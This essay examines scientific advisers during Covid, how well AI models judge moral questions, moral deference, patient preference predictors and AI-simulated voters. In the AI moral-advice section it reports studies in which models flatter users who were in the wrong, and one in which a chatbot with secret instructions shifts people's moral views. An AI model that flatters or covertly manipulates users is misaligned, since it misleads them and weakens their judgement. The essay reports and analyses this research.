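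In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles an individual expert can take. A "pure scientist" publishes findings and takes no interest in their use, while a "science arbiter" answers factual questions that politicians ask. An "issue advocate" argues for one policy. An "honest broker" sets out the range of policies and what each would probably do, so that politicians have more to choose from. Pielke thinks the right role depends on how much people disagree about values. If a tornado is approaching a building, everyone inside wants to survive, and news of its path nearly settles what to do. Biology can't settle a dispute about abortion in that way. Covid looked more like the tornado in the third week of March, when hospitals seemed about to fail, but not by summer, when the choice was between opening pubs and opening schools.

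Hallett's proposals would make SAGE more of an honest broker. She wants its minutes to record how confident the group is, and she suggests that it give ministers a range of options. Woolhouse had complained that giving ministers a single agreed view steers them towards one course of action. Van-Tam defended consensus, arguing that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which expert to believe and end up acting on one person's view.

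Under Pielke's broker model, politicians must still notice when an expert has slipped a value judgement into the options. Moore (2020), in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, considers who might check for this. In "representative" expertise, elected politicians question the experts on everyone's behalf, and parliaments need their own research staff to do so. The House of Commons did not vote on England's lockdown rules until early May 2020, more than five weeks after they took effect. In "participatory" expertise, citizens question experts and then report their conclusions, as NICE's Citizens Council did.

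"Associative" expertise belongs to groups that organise around a cause and acquire knowledge of their own. Moore's example is the AIDS activists who learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and who could threaten to stop taking part. A looser example from the pandemic is Independent SAGE, which David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up in spring 2020 to give advice in public, largely because the official group was so secretive. Moore recognises that while outside experts can expose the value judgements in official advice, they can also weaken trust in a sound consensus, for instance on vaccination.

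### Should advisers recommend a policy?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch studied SAGE's early minutes for *Science and Policy in Extremis* (2021). He distinguishes "normatively light" advice, which describes what the options would do, from "normatively heavy" advice, which recommends one. He thinks advisers should normally keep their advice light, so that everyone can see that politicians made the choice, but may give heavy advice in a grave emergency. Birch therefore doesn't blame SAGE for backing a strategy in early 2020. He thinks its main mistake was to rely too heavily on one set of "reasonable worst-case" assumptions.

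Light advice can leave a minister without help. After a meeting about schools on 4 May 2020, Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson was "clearly bamboozled". A minister that confused who receives four options and no recommendation may assume they are equally good, even if every scientist present thinks one would be a disaster. Light advice is also never completely neutral, because it involves inductive risk. Advisers have to decide, for example, how much evidence of spread by people without symptoms they need before they warn of it.

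When scientific advice carries great weight, ministers can more easily claim that they had no choice. Advisers can reduce this danger by stating the aim of each recommendation. On 18 March 2020, SAGE advised closing schools nationally, as soon as practicable, to keep intensive care units from running out of capacity. Because SAGE stated this aim, a minister who thought another aim more important could see what he would be rejecting.

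Some scientists avoid making recommendations because they fear losing the public's trust. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this fear in 2017 by showing each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain finding to a call for a particular policy. Readers found him about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one that called for limits on emissions from coal power stations. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and reported in 2025 that 52% thought scientists should be more involved in making policy.

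Openly taking a party's side is riskier. Floyd Zhang showed a random half of 4,260 Americans a message saying that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 election. Among Donald Trump's supporters, the message greatly reduced trust in *Nature* and somewhat reduced trust in scientists generally. Trump supporters who saw it were also 38% less likely to request *Nature* articles about Covid vaccines when offered them. Biden's supporters hardly changed their views. An endorsement is much more partisan than advice to close schools, and none of these studies tested an official adviser during an emergency. Still, people who disliked the conclusion were the most likely to stop listening, and in an epidemic their behaviour affects everyone else's risk.

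## AI models as moral advisers

The scientists who advised ministers during the pandemic could estimate how many deaths closing schools would prevent, but their training gave them no special insight into how much schooling was worth giving up to prevent those deaths. An AI model that judged moral questions better than people do would be accurate about values themselves, so the objection that forecasts can't settle value questions would not apply to it.

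Most tests of AI systems' moral judgement measure either how closely a model's verdicts match average opinion or how good its advice seems to readers. A model could do well on both and still be wrong. For example, in a country where nearly everyone accepted slavery, a model that matched average opinion would accept it too, and most readers would find its reasons sensible.

### Matching average opinion

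Delphi, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2021, was an early attempt to teach a machine everyday morality. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its developers trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, taken from existing collections made by paid online workers. A user described an action, and Delphi answered with a verdict such as "it's rude". *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that on new situations from the same collections, Delphi gave the expected answer 80.4% of the time when choosing between good, bad and neutral, and 94.5% of the time when it only had to separate the bad from everything else.

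Some of those answers had little to do with morality. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and gave a negative judgment of Mormons drinking coffee, which reflects a rule of one religion.

General-purpose models soon closely matched human moral ratings without such training. In *Can AI language models replace human participants* (2023), the psychologists Danica Dillion and Kurt Gray and their colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings with people's. They gave the model 16 scenarios and then asked it about 464 others, according to Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023). The acts ranged from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. The correlation between the model's ratings and the average human ratings was 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

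A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, which they can do without being the same. If people rate five acts −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model rates them −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the ratings agree on only one act. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared the moral ratings of two OpenAI models with those of 940 people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the correlation was high but the ratings clearly differed in 52 of 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

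Averages also hide disagreement. If half the public rates an act −4 and the other half rates it +4, a model that answers 0 matches the average exactly but no individual's rating. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) found that models reproduce the range of opinion better when researchers ask them how widely people's answers vary. But the models were bad at estimating how far off their own answers were.

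For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models for their verdicts and reasons on 500 short moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict 88% or 89% of the time, about as often as the human annotators agreed with one another. People and models also explained why everyday acts were wrong by choosing from a list of principles such as harm or honesty, and a person's choices overlapped with a model's by only 35%. Machidon and colleagues conclude that a model can agree with people's verdicts without sharing their values. But two people's choices overlapped by only 42%, so most of that gap also exists between one person and another. The models' choices overlapped with each other by 69%, so asking three leading models for their reasons gives less varied answers than asking three people.

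### Advice that readers prefer

In 2025 Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column without knowing that an AI had written some of it. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. GPT-4o also used more positive and more moral language, which may explain part of its lead.

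In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with two weaknesses of such comparisons. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would copy his style, and their raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and people recruited online. Raters who saw one piece of advice at a time found Appiah's advice and the model's about equally useful. Those who had to choose between the two picked the model's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their preference could easily be due to chance.

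In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues tested whether people would want such advice. Before seeing any, participants preferred a human expert in 72.6% of cases. That share fell to 53.2% among those who read both answers with labels showing who wrote them, and to 46.3% among those who read them without labels.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, so these studies probably understate how well an AI can now write a column. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees no reason to trust the average judgement of people casually rating answers online over Appiah's own. Using a newer model wouldn't remove this objection, but a defender can reply that people may recognise good advice they couldn't have written, as with the shoes in Viehoff's example.

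But readers also like advice that takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong 51% of the time.

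Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. Training a model to earn high ratings might therefore make its answers less critical of users who have behaved badly.

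### What the advice does to people's own judgement

AI advice can also change what people think is right. In 2023, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* showed that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one life to save five and sometimes against it, depending on the question's wording. Its advice still influenced the 767 people whose answers the researchers analysed.

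*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) tested whether 165 people would conform to answers to moral dilemmas that went against generally accepted norms. An AI that gave reasons for these answers swayed people about as much as a human majority did.

A chatbot's influence on people's moral judgments can last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an unqualified relative. Each person then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change the rating. Where people had first judged harshly, their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where they had first judged leniently, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Participants found this chatbot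 no more convincing than one that discussed a neutral topic with them.

People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time anyway. The acts people discussed with the neutral chatbot had first been rated near the middle of the scale, so they are a poor test of whether this happened here. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this explanation, but someone should repeat the experiment with many more people.

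### The problem of checking

A weather forecast can be checked against the weather, but no later event can show whether a moral judgment was right. Suppose a woman consults an AI model and gets the answer that she may move her father into a care home against his wishes. Later events will show whether he is safer there and whether she regrets the move, but not whether she was entitled to make it. To assess the model's answer, researchers can only compare it with other moral judgments.

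As the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?* explains, the philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that we have no independent way to identify the better judges of controversial moral questions, so we should give other people's opinions on them as much weight as our own. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, replies that supporters of gender equality and same-sex marriage now have good reason to think that they judge these issues better than their opponents do. If he is right, people can sometimes identify the better judge without an outcome to check, but they still have to examine the arguments to do so.

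Asking people later whether they were glad to have the advice is not a reliable check either. If a chatbot can change someone's moral views for two weeks or more, that person may approve of its advice because the chatbot changed the standard they use to judge it.

### Indirect evidence of accuracy

A defender of AI advisers can look for signs of good judgement, such as consistency, that can be checked without knowing the right answers. If a model gives opposite verdicts on two descriptions of the same case, at least one verdict must be wrong. A model that changes its verdict in 24% of cases must therefore be wrong at least 12% of the time, averaged over the two descriptions.

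Simple rewording usually doesn't change recent models' moral judgments. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine out of ten reworded scenarios. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable change in four models' choices on 262 reworded questions, including one about whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first.

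Changing who tells the story is a harder test. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4.1, on 2,939 quarrels from the same Reddit forum. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as might have changed if the researchers had asked again. Retelling the quarrel in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual phrases, altered 24.3%. How the researchers asked for a verdict mattered even more. Two structured sets of instructions produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

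Even perfect consistency wouldn't show that a model was right, since a fanatic can be consistent too. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model by rewarding the moral arguments that the model itself rated highest. Swapping the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of difficult cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. But its accuracy at matching fables with their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it was about as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story.

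AI models also have an advantage in breadth, having learned from far more text than anyone could read. In an earlier study, philosophers wrote checklists of the points that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, and leading models' essays covered only about 70% of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, gave models the same task as the philosophers, writing checklists. Three leading models' checklists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. In a larger comparison, 11 models raised 5,748 points that the philosophers had missed and omitted 2,542 that the philosophers had raised.

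This is good evidence that models can identify which considerations matter. But a very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81% of the philosophers' points with its checklists and only 54% with its essays. Listing considerations therefore seems easier than organising them into a sound answer, which Zhu and Lazar acknowledge is a separate skill. A model can list the woman's health, her father's wishes and the cost of care without being able to judge how much weight each deserves.

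Models avoid some sources of human bias, such as tiredness or having an inheritance at stake, and this might also count in their favour. But PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models preferred doing nothing over acting even more strongly than people do. The models also favoured one answer to yes-or-no questions, a bias that people didn't share. These results, along with the flattery that Cheng and colleagues found, suggest that models have different biases from people, and nobody knows whether they are less biased overall.

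The remaining test is agreement with verdicts that almost nobody doubts, such as that torturing a child for fun is wrong. This test can rule out terrible judges, but it can't rank the ones who pass. Engineers can check a thermometer in ice water and boiling water and then trust it at the temperatures in between because they know how it works across that range. There is no similar reason to expect a model that is right about torture to be right about assisted dying.

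Easy cases are also the most likely to appear many times in a model's training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Near-universal agreement can also be mistaken. A model that condemned slavery would have failed the test in the slave-owning country.

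A model's moral advice can be worth listening to if the model is consistent, well informed and right about easy cases. Such advice deserves more attention than advice from a model that lacks these qualities. But checking for them is a much better way to identify bad judges than to show that a model is wiser than the people it advises.

### Are there moral experts?

In a short 1972 paper, *Moral Experts*, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that some people are likely to be better moral judges than others. Someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to gather facts and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone who lacks both the training and the time. On this view, moral philosophers have an advantage, though they can still be wrong. An AI model seems to have the same advantage, since it can set out the arguments and work through them quickly.

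David Archard replied in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011) that philosophers can't claim to know better than other people what is right. They build and test their theories using common-sense morality, which everyone has, and reject a theory that clashes too badly with it. This objection is strong against philosophers who claim special access to moral truth, but weaker against Singer's modest claim. Anyone can hold two moral beliefs that conflict, and training may make a person better at noticing the conflict and working out which belief to give up.

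In a 2012 study, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether training has this effect. They gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one dilemma, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man into its path. In another, they can save the five by flipping a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the other participants'. It even affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

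In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman had participants pause and think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who said they were experts on the issue were no less susceptible than the others.

These experiments undermine the idea that training protects people from irrelevant influences, but they don't refute Singer. He was describing people who study a question for a long time, and a philosopher who spends years on animal welfare may judge it well despite giving unstable answers in a short survey. Order effects are also a kind of inconsistency, and a model without them could still be wrong, as the Google experiment suggests.

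Even people who believe in moral experts disagree about who they are. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that what makes someone a moral expert depends on which moral theory is true. If morality is about producing the best consequences, an expert needs to be good at estimating and comparing them. If it is about good character, the best judge may be a kind and experienced nurse who has never read any philosophy.

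### Taking someone's word for it

Zagzebski's account of epistemic authority allows a user who knows that a model is a better moral judge to simply adopt its verdicts, but many people find this strange. In Pierson and Gibert's interview *Sarah McGrath*, McGrath gives the example of a man who thinks eating meat is fine but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him it is wrong. His deference seems odd, though it would not seem odd for him to turn left because she had a better sense of direction.

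McGrath calls it pure moral deference when a husband has all the same facts as his wife and defers only to her moral judgement. Deferring to someone who knows more about farms, or who can see a quarrel more clearly from outside it, is less strange. McGrath mentions Montaigne's suggestion that people in a quarrel should ask a passing stranger. A chatbot that flatters its user behaves more like the user's friend than like this stranger, even though a chatbot might seem ideal for the role.

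One explanation for why pure deference seems strange is that there are no moral facts for anyone to be an expert on. McGrath presented this as a puzzle for people who believe in such facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers them another explanation, which is that we usually regard other people as our moral equals. Deferring to them is odd in the same way as looking out of a window and asking the person next to you what the weather is like. If this is right, deferring to a model would stop seeming strange once it was clearly the better judge. McGrath herself sees nothing wrong with moral deference in principle, but has doubts about how to identify the expert.

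The philosopher Alison Hills objects that deference doesn't provide moral understanding, even when the expert is right. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she argues that acting well means doing the right thing for the right reasons, which requires understanding why it is right. Someone with that understanding can explain the reasons and apply them to a new case. A man who avoids meat only because his wife told him that eating it is wrong wouldn't know what to think about leather or eggs without asking her again.

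David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that other people's safety matters more than one's own moral achievement. His example is a man who tends to support his country's wars at first and later decides they were unjust, while a friend judges them correctly from the start. When the next war comes, the man should defer to his friend. If he relies on his own judgement so that he can act from understanding, he accepts a higher risk of supporting the killing of innocent people.

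Enoch's argument is convincing when the stakes for others are high and the better judge is easy to identify. In his example, the better judge is easy to identify because the man eventually agrees with his friend every time. That is a kind of track record, but it is useful only if the man would have changed his mind without his friend's influence.

A model can explain its verdict at any length. A user who follows the explanation and finds it sound is no longer deferring, and may gain the understanding that Hills wants. But asking for reasons may not be enough to satisfy both philosophers, because people can find an explanation convincing without being able to tell whether it is any good. In the conformity experiment, an AI's explanations helped persuade people to accept answers that most of us would reject.

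### From private advice to public decisions

Enoch's argument is stronger in public life. A bad judgment about whether to forgive a brother mostly harms the family, whereas a health minister's moral mistakes can harm thousands of strangers. Those strangers have little reason to care whether the minister personally understands why a policy is right, as long as the policy is right.

People affected by a decision need to be given reasons for it. Suppose a health authority closes a rural maternity ward and explains only that an AI model judged the closure fair. The residents can't dispute this judgement, because the authority hasn't told them why the savings should outweigh the longer journeys. If the authority adopts the model's argument and defends it in public, the residents have an argument they can dispute. The justification for the closure then depends on the quality of that argument, and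 the model's reputation for good judgement adds little.

Choosing an adviser is also harder for a country than for a person. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's moral outlook can ignore its advice or try another, but a public body has to choose one source of advice for everybody, including people who reject the adviser's values. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early example, a system called MedEthEx that learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist. The ethicist scored possible responses to each case on four duties, such as respecting patients' autonomy. MedEthEx could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so a hospital that used it would have adopted one person's views. Training on millions of people's opinions avoids relying on a single ethicist, but someone still has to decide whose opinions to include and what to do when they conflict.

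A widely used model would also repeat its mistakes everywhere. A hospital ethics committee that cares too little about patients' wishes harms the patients of one hospital, and a committee elsewhere may notice. If every hospital followed the same model, fewer would do things differently, and the mistake would be harder to notice. Consulting a second company's model may not help much, because the models' reasons were similar in the study by Machidon and colleagues.

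Whoever describes the case to the model may gain power too. People who mislead a chatbot about their private quarrels mostly mislead themselves, but a ministry that wanted to close the ward could describe it as an outdated unit with few patients, while the residents could describe a mother in labour on an icy road. Both accounts might be true. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a story changed nearly a quarter of the verdicts, so a careful authority would submit both accounts and publish any difference between the answers.

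A public body can benefit from a model's broad knowledge without trusting its moral verdicts. If it planned to close a hospital ward, it could use the model to look for effects its staff had overlooked, a search that might show that women without cars would have the longest journeys. Officials and residents could check that fact and argue about how much it should count, without having to believe that the model was a better moral judge than they were.

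## Predicting people's choices instead of asking them

A system that predicted what people would choose for themselves would need no moral insight. Its predictions would be about value questions, but they could be checked against people's actual choices. Unlike Brennan's simulated oracle, which estimates what voters would want if they were better informed, it would predict the choices of people as they are. If it were accurate enough, asking people might seem a waste of their time. The case for it is strongest in medicine, where some patients can't answer.

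### Patients who cannot speak

When a patient in a coma needs treatment, doctors in many countries turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate has to use "substituted judgment", which means deciding as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that doctors ought to act on the answer. Forecasting can help only with the factual question.

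Relatives are not very good at predicting what patients would choose. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said what they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and the surrogates separately guessed their answers. The guesses were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't make the guesses more accurate.

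The same researchers then tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) describe in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* The rule assumes that people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. In the situations where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68%, probably because these situations were easier to judge.)

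In 2014 Wendler and the bioethicist Annette Rid proposed a more refined tool, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey large numbers of people about which treatments they would want and record their age, religion, education and other traits. A statistical model could then estimate, for example, that 80% of people like the patient would refuse a ventilator. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on material from the patient's own life, such as emails, health records and interviews, ideally with permission given in advance.

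Nobody had tested a full version of the personalised predictor when its inventors reviewed the debate in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), but simpler tools exist. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6% of the time, and even the one that used only demographic data was more accurate than the participants' partners. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues report 70.5% accuracy for GPT-4, though it was predicting the choices of 50 synthetic patients built from real people's answers.

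These tests are unavoidably limited because researchers have to run them on people who are imagining an illness. If a patient never wakes up, no one can find out whether the prediction was right. People's wishes also change, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their minds about end-of-life care.

### A right answer without the patient's reasons

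Suppose a retired teacher would refuse a ventilator because she watched her brother die on one. Her doctors don't know this, but they know that 80% of retired teachers would refuse, so they withhold the ventilator. They have done what she wanted, but her reason played no part in their decision. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents this as a threat to autonomy, since medical decisions should reflect a patient's own values rather than correlations with race, age or income.

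A personalised predictor could partly meet the objection. In an example Earp and colleagues discuss, the predictor cites an email from 1990 in which a man wrote that he would never want to live on without being able to communicate. His family can then consider how much the email should count. Without such evidence, doctors may have to choose between a guess based on similar people and a relative's less accurate guess, and it is hard to see how the relative's guess shows the patient more respect.

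Predictions based on group statistics can also be accurate on average but consistently wrong about a minority. In one American survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that applied this answer to everybody would be right about three-quarters of them but wrong about everyone else, including those who want treatment for religious reasons.

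The designers of a predictor must also decide what it should predict. Suppose a man would refuse an injection only because he is terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues agree with the philosopher Schwan that the predictor should recommend the injection, because it ought to follow his deeper values rather than the choice he would make. No outcome can show which of his choices express his real values, so this approach gives up the main advantage of predicting choices, even though it seems humane.

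Relatives may have a claim to decide that doesn't depend on accuracy. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had acted on the patient's best interests rather than on a guess about the patient's wishes.

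Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether it matters more which decision is made or who makes it. Patients can answer this while they are well, by naming a surrogate or by asking doctors to follow a predictor. If a father names his daughter, she has authority because he chose her, not because she predicts his wishes well, since chosen surrogates are no more accurate than others. If doctors overruled her because an algorithm was slightly more accurate, they would be setting aside the only choice they knew he had made.

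### Simulated citizens

Unlike patients in a coma, voters can say what they want. But most wouldn't have time to vote on every law, so some researchers want software to vote on their behalf.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since updated with newer models) is the best-known attempt to simulate individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, and answered many of the same questions again two weeks later. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview and survey answers, except the answers it had to predict, and asked it to respond as that person would.

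An early version of this study became known for an accuracy of 85%, which many readers took to mean that the simulations got 85% of the answers right. It was in fact a ratio. The researchers had divided the simulations' accuracy by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later, on the grounds that no one should expect a model to match a person better than that person does. The new version gives the underlying figures for questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes:

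| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts alone | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

By the old method of reporting, the best simulation would score 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or about 92%. Comparing it with a guess of the most common answer is more informative. People's own consistency is 20.2 percentage points above that baseline, and the simulation is 13.5 points above it, or about two-thirds of the way. This is impressive for a two-hour interview and some surveys, but the simulation still gets more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

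In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which every citizen would have a software delegate. People who elect a politician have to accept all of that politician's policies, including some they dislike. A delegate trained on its owner's views could represent those views on each policy separately.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), Gudiño-Rosero describes a test he ran with Hidalgo and Umberto Grandi. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies taken from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained language models on the choices of half the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In most comparisons, the models also did better than assuming that left-wing volunteers always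 prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's.

This was not quite a test of Hidalgo's proposal, because the models were given facts such as a volunteer's age, education and political leaning, but not the volunteer's earlier choices, which a personal delegate would learn from. The models were also small by today's standards, so a modern delegate would probably do better.

### Minority views, new issues and changes of mind

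In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report a harder test. They built simulations, or "digital twins", of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, then asked both the people and their twins further questions in 19 studies. Many of the studies were new, so their results couldn't have been in the language model's training data. Across 164 measures, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20, and it was lower on political subjects. The twins estimated the public's average answer about as well as a poll of ten people would.

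Familiarity seems to explain part of the difference from Park's results. The General Social Survey asks about subjects that the interviews and surveys also covered. When Peng and colleagues repeated a famous experiment on people's tendency to accept the default option, the twins showed the tendency strongly, but the twins did not show it in a newly designed experiment. But a delegate would be most useful for new bills, on which its owner has not yet said anything.

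The errors are also uneven across groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were less accurate for people with low incomes, little education or political views far from the centre. The Brazilian models did worse for people without a degree, and worse for both conservatives and centrists than for the left. Park and colleagues' best simulations were much more even, because the remaining gaps in accuracy by education, income and ideology were no larger than the gaps in how consistently those groups answered the questions themselves. But even these simulations made people's opinions fit their ideology more neatly than they do, so a delegate could easily misjudge a voter such as a conservative who favours strict gun laws.

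People also change their minds. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulated respondents with real people who answered the same questions ten days apart. The real people switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases. With one language model, several common methods produced about twice that rate, while a new method produced 7.4%. With another language model, the new method produced 0.4%. A simulation could also match the overall rate and still be wrong about which people switch. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes language models as weak at modelling change over time.

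### Right about most voters, wrong about the vote

Suppose the technology improves until a system is right 95% of the time for each voter, measured over many votes. A country of a million voters then has to decide whether to build a railway. In a real referendum, 510,000 people would vote for it and 490,000 against. The system predicts all million votes and, as usual, gets 50,000 of them wrong. The result depends on whose votes those are:

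| Supporters counted as opponents | Opponents counted as supporters | Predicted support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,500 | 24,500 | 509,000 | Passes |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | 500,000 | Tie |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 480,000 | Fails |

In the first row, the system wrongly predicts the votes of 5% of each side, so the mistakes almost cancel out. In the last row it is just as accurate overall, but most of its mistakes are about supporters, and the railway loses a vote it should have won. If all 50,000 mistakes went the same way, the system could reverse any result closer than 55 to 45. Having more voters wouldn't help, just as it doesn't help with the shared mistakes that undermine Condorcet's jury theorem.

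Errors of this kind are likely when something affects many voters at once, such as a recent flood that closed the roads and made a railway more attractive. They can also come from the model itself. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers favored paying taxes to improve health care for everyone, and using algorithms in hiring, more than the real people's answers did. A referendum on a health tax could therefore pass on the twins' predicted votes even if most of the real voters opposed it.

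A defender could reasonably reply that officials can correct the total by asking 10,000 randomly chosen voters how they would vote and comparing their answers with the predictions. In the last row of the table, they would find about 400 supporters counted as opponents and about 100 opponents counted as supporters. But this correction requires asking people, and officials would have to repeat it for every close vote.

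### What a perfect prediction would leave out

Even if predictions were never wrong, a surgeon who knew that a conscious patient would agree to an operation would still have to ask. By saying "yes", the patient gives the surgeon permission he didn't have before, as well as evidence of what the patient wants. Similarly, someone who correctly predicts that a neighbour would sell her car for £5,000 can't leave the money on her doorstep and drive the car away.

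On one view, voting is also an act of this kind. Voters authorise some people to govern, and by taking part in a fair procedure they commit themselves to accepting the result even if they lose. If a prediction replaces their votes, it can show which party they would have authorised, but they have not authorised anyone.

People who don't vote still have to obey the law, so its authority can't depend on each person's having voted. It could depend on everyone's having had the chance to vote on equal terms. This would fit Viehoff's suspicion that people have reason to obey officials partly because they chose them as equals. A government that replaced elections with predictions would take that chance away. Hidalgo's proposal is much easier to defend because people would keep that chance, since the delegate would be voluntary and its owner could overrule it at any time.

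The value of the power to overrule depends on whether people use it. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public website where AI agents interview their users and then take part in discussions while the users are away. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the site revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 began with the same words.

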